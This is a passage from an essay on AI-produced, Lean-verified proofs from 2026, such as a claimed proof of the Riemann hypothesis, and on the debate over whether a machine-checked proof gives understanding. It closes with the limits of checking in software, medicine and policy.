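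J. L. Nielsen argued in a manuscript that the proof was invalid because some definitions inside it were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes an independent audit of the archive that addresses this objection. A trivial definition in the final statement would be fatal, since the theorem might then establish almost nothing, but the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. A trivial definition inside the proof doesn't invalidate it, because a condition that everything satisfies gives later steps no information, and the kernel checked that those steps follow anyway.

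### Explaining the proof afterwards

The outline of the argument is fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three stages. The first uses deep results in number theory to put an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. According to the second, a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, would make those sums larger than the bound allows. The third uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left.

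The difficulty lies in the first stage. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the Lean proof and then began writing a guide to it with help from several AI models. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also describes how Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the code in two much shorter editions. Olga Holtz drew on all this work to write her own short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026).

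| Date | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| 22 November | Guide for human readers, second draft | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main bound |
| 25 November | Shortened Lean proof, compact edition | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| 25 November | Shortened Lean proof, readable edition | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
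| 2 December | Short derivation for human readers | A short paper | One arithmetic bound |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were not essential to the proof. The edition meant for reading is four times as long as the compact one, since a shorter proof is not always easier to read.

Both texts for human readers stop at the hard arithmetic. By early December, a reader could follow why the bound implies the hypothesis but still had to rely on Lean for why the bound holds. Some specialists may understand more than these drafts contain. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof.

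### Results that were easier to understand

Other AI results from 2026 needed no such reconstruction. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The calculation shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain where such a map could come from, so Tao also published a "digestion" that explains the example to mathematicians.

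In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard problems have faster algorithms than most computer scientists had thought possible. The first, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the second is to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Their improvements are better evidence that they understood the proof than a summary would have been, because it is hard to strengthen an argument without understanding it.

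Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, an idealized model of fluids, which had both a readable paper and a Lean version, ranked first. A Navier–Stokes proof ranked second because its strategy was clear but its paper needed more work. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked last. All three relied heavily on AI, so using AI does not by itself determine whether people can read the result.

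Readable proofs have the opposite weakness. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

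### Is a proof that nobody understands enough?

Thomas Hales gives most weight to certainty. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Such reliability used to take years of human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years, and Hales's project began partly because his original proof had been so hard to check. In 1993, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn raised a related concern, warning that a brilliant idea with an incomplete proof, such as William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, could block a field instead of inspiring it.

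Thurston replied in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding from a proof. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) defend this view in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp, share and reuse. In the past, nobody could write an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so logical proofs were normally intelligible too. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. In De Toffoli and Duede's view, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was therefore an answer to the problem but not yet a solution. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem and says that a proof provides "not only certitude, but also understanding".

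A famous problem is valuable partly because of the methods people invent while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) also warned in September that an AI solution could "contaminate" the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of such methods. The early response to the Riemann proof is mildly encouraging, since many people immediately began shortening and explaining it, but it is too soon to know whether new methods will result.

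These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use theorems for different purposes. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, and nobody who uses the test has to understand why. But a number theorist who wants to adapt the proof to another problem can do very little with a certificate. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, accepts both points. According to Torres, he expected the Riemann proof to stand because of the Lean check, but thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

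### How the field is responding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its program committee believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Even with this limit, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

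The video rule tests whether authors understand their proofs, which Lean cannot check, but a good talk doesn't show that the theorem is true. The test is also fairly weak, because an author could read out a script that a model wrote. A live discussion, in which an expert could ask why a step works or what happens if an assumption fails, would be harder to fake, but also much harder to organize for 1,665 papers.

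In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor explains how he uses Lean and AI to verify his own papers, and gives instructions for colleagues with no special training. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), by contrast, Tao invited people to use AI to improve human understanding of a known argument rather than replace it.

Some enthusiasts want to formalize all of mathematics as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but warn that careless work would probably do lasting damage. For example, if later projects build on definitions of the sporadic groups that nobody has checked, every theorem about those groups could be formally correct and still be about the wrong objects.

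### Partial certificates outside mathematics

Other fields also have checks that don't require trusting the author, but each covers less than a proof does. Programmers, for example, can test a program that lists the numbers two lists have in common by giving it the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 and checking that it returns a single 1. Passing shows that the program handles this example, but doesn't guarantee that it handles others. Even two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, so nobody can test them all.

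A formal proof can cover every input, and con-leche shows that this is practical for some serious software. But programmers, like mathematicians, still have to state what they want, and they can get it wrong. The wrong assertion in the earlier experiment required two 1s, so a correct program would have failed it and a program that did not remove repeats could have passed.

Recalculation is another partial certificate. Anyone can redo the arithmetic for the invented rash and confirm that odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by nine for each of the two findings, become 27 to 1. But this doesn't test whether nine was the right figure or whether the two findings were independent. Likewise, a scientist who reruns an AI system's analysis on the same data can catch a mistake in the code but not a badly calibrated instrument.

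Replicating an experiment tests the claim against the world, but it can't make the claim certain. Suppose a second laboratory has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it is real and a 5 percent chance of seeming to detect it if it is not. A positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.8/0.05, or 16. A reader who started at 50 percent should now be about 94 percent confident. This assumes the laboratories don't share a mistake, such as using the same contaminated samples.

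These checks can still save an expert's time. If software has confirmed the dose calculation and found each quoted sentence in the cited guideline, the dermatologist can spend her minute on the patient. The risk is that people treat a check on one part of an argument as approval of the whole, like the doctors who gave up correct answers because a cited passage seemed supportive.

### Where checking stops

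A diagnosis depends on premises that no program can certify from the text. The dermatologist could replace "ringworm is always scaly" with a more accurate premise, such as "ringworm is scaly in 90 percent of untreated patients", and Lean could verify the resulting calculation. Someone would still have to know that this patient was untreated. Software can search her record for a prescription, but the record won't show that she borrowed a tube of cream from her sister, so a doctor has to ask her.

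Policy judgements share this problem, and they also depend on how people weigh benefits against harms. Suppose a health service is deciding whether pharmacists may sell stronger steroid creams without a prescription. Analysts can recalculate how many people with eczema would get treatment sooner, and researchers can replicate the studies of how often the creams hide an infection. Two officials could accept all these figures and still disagree, because one gives more weight to quick relief for many people and the other to serious harm for a few. A proof assistant could show which policy follows from each set of weights, but the officials would still have to choose the weights.
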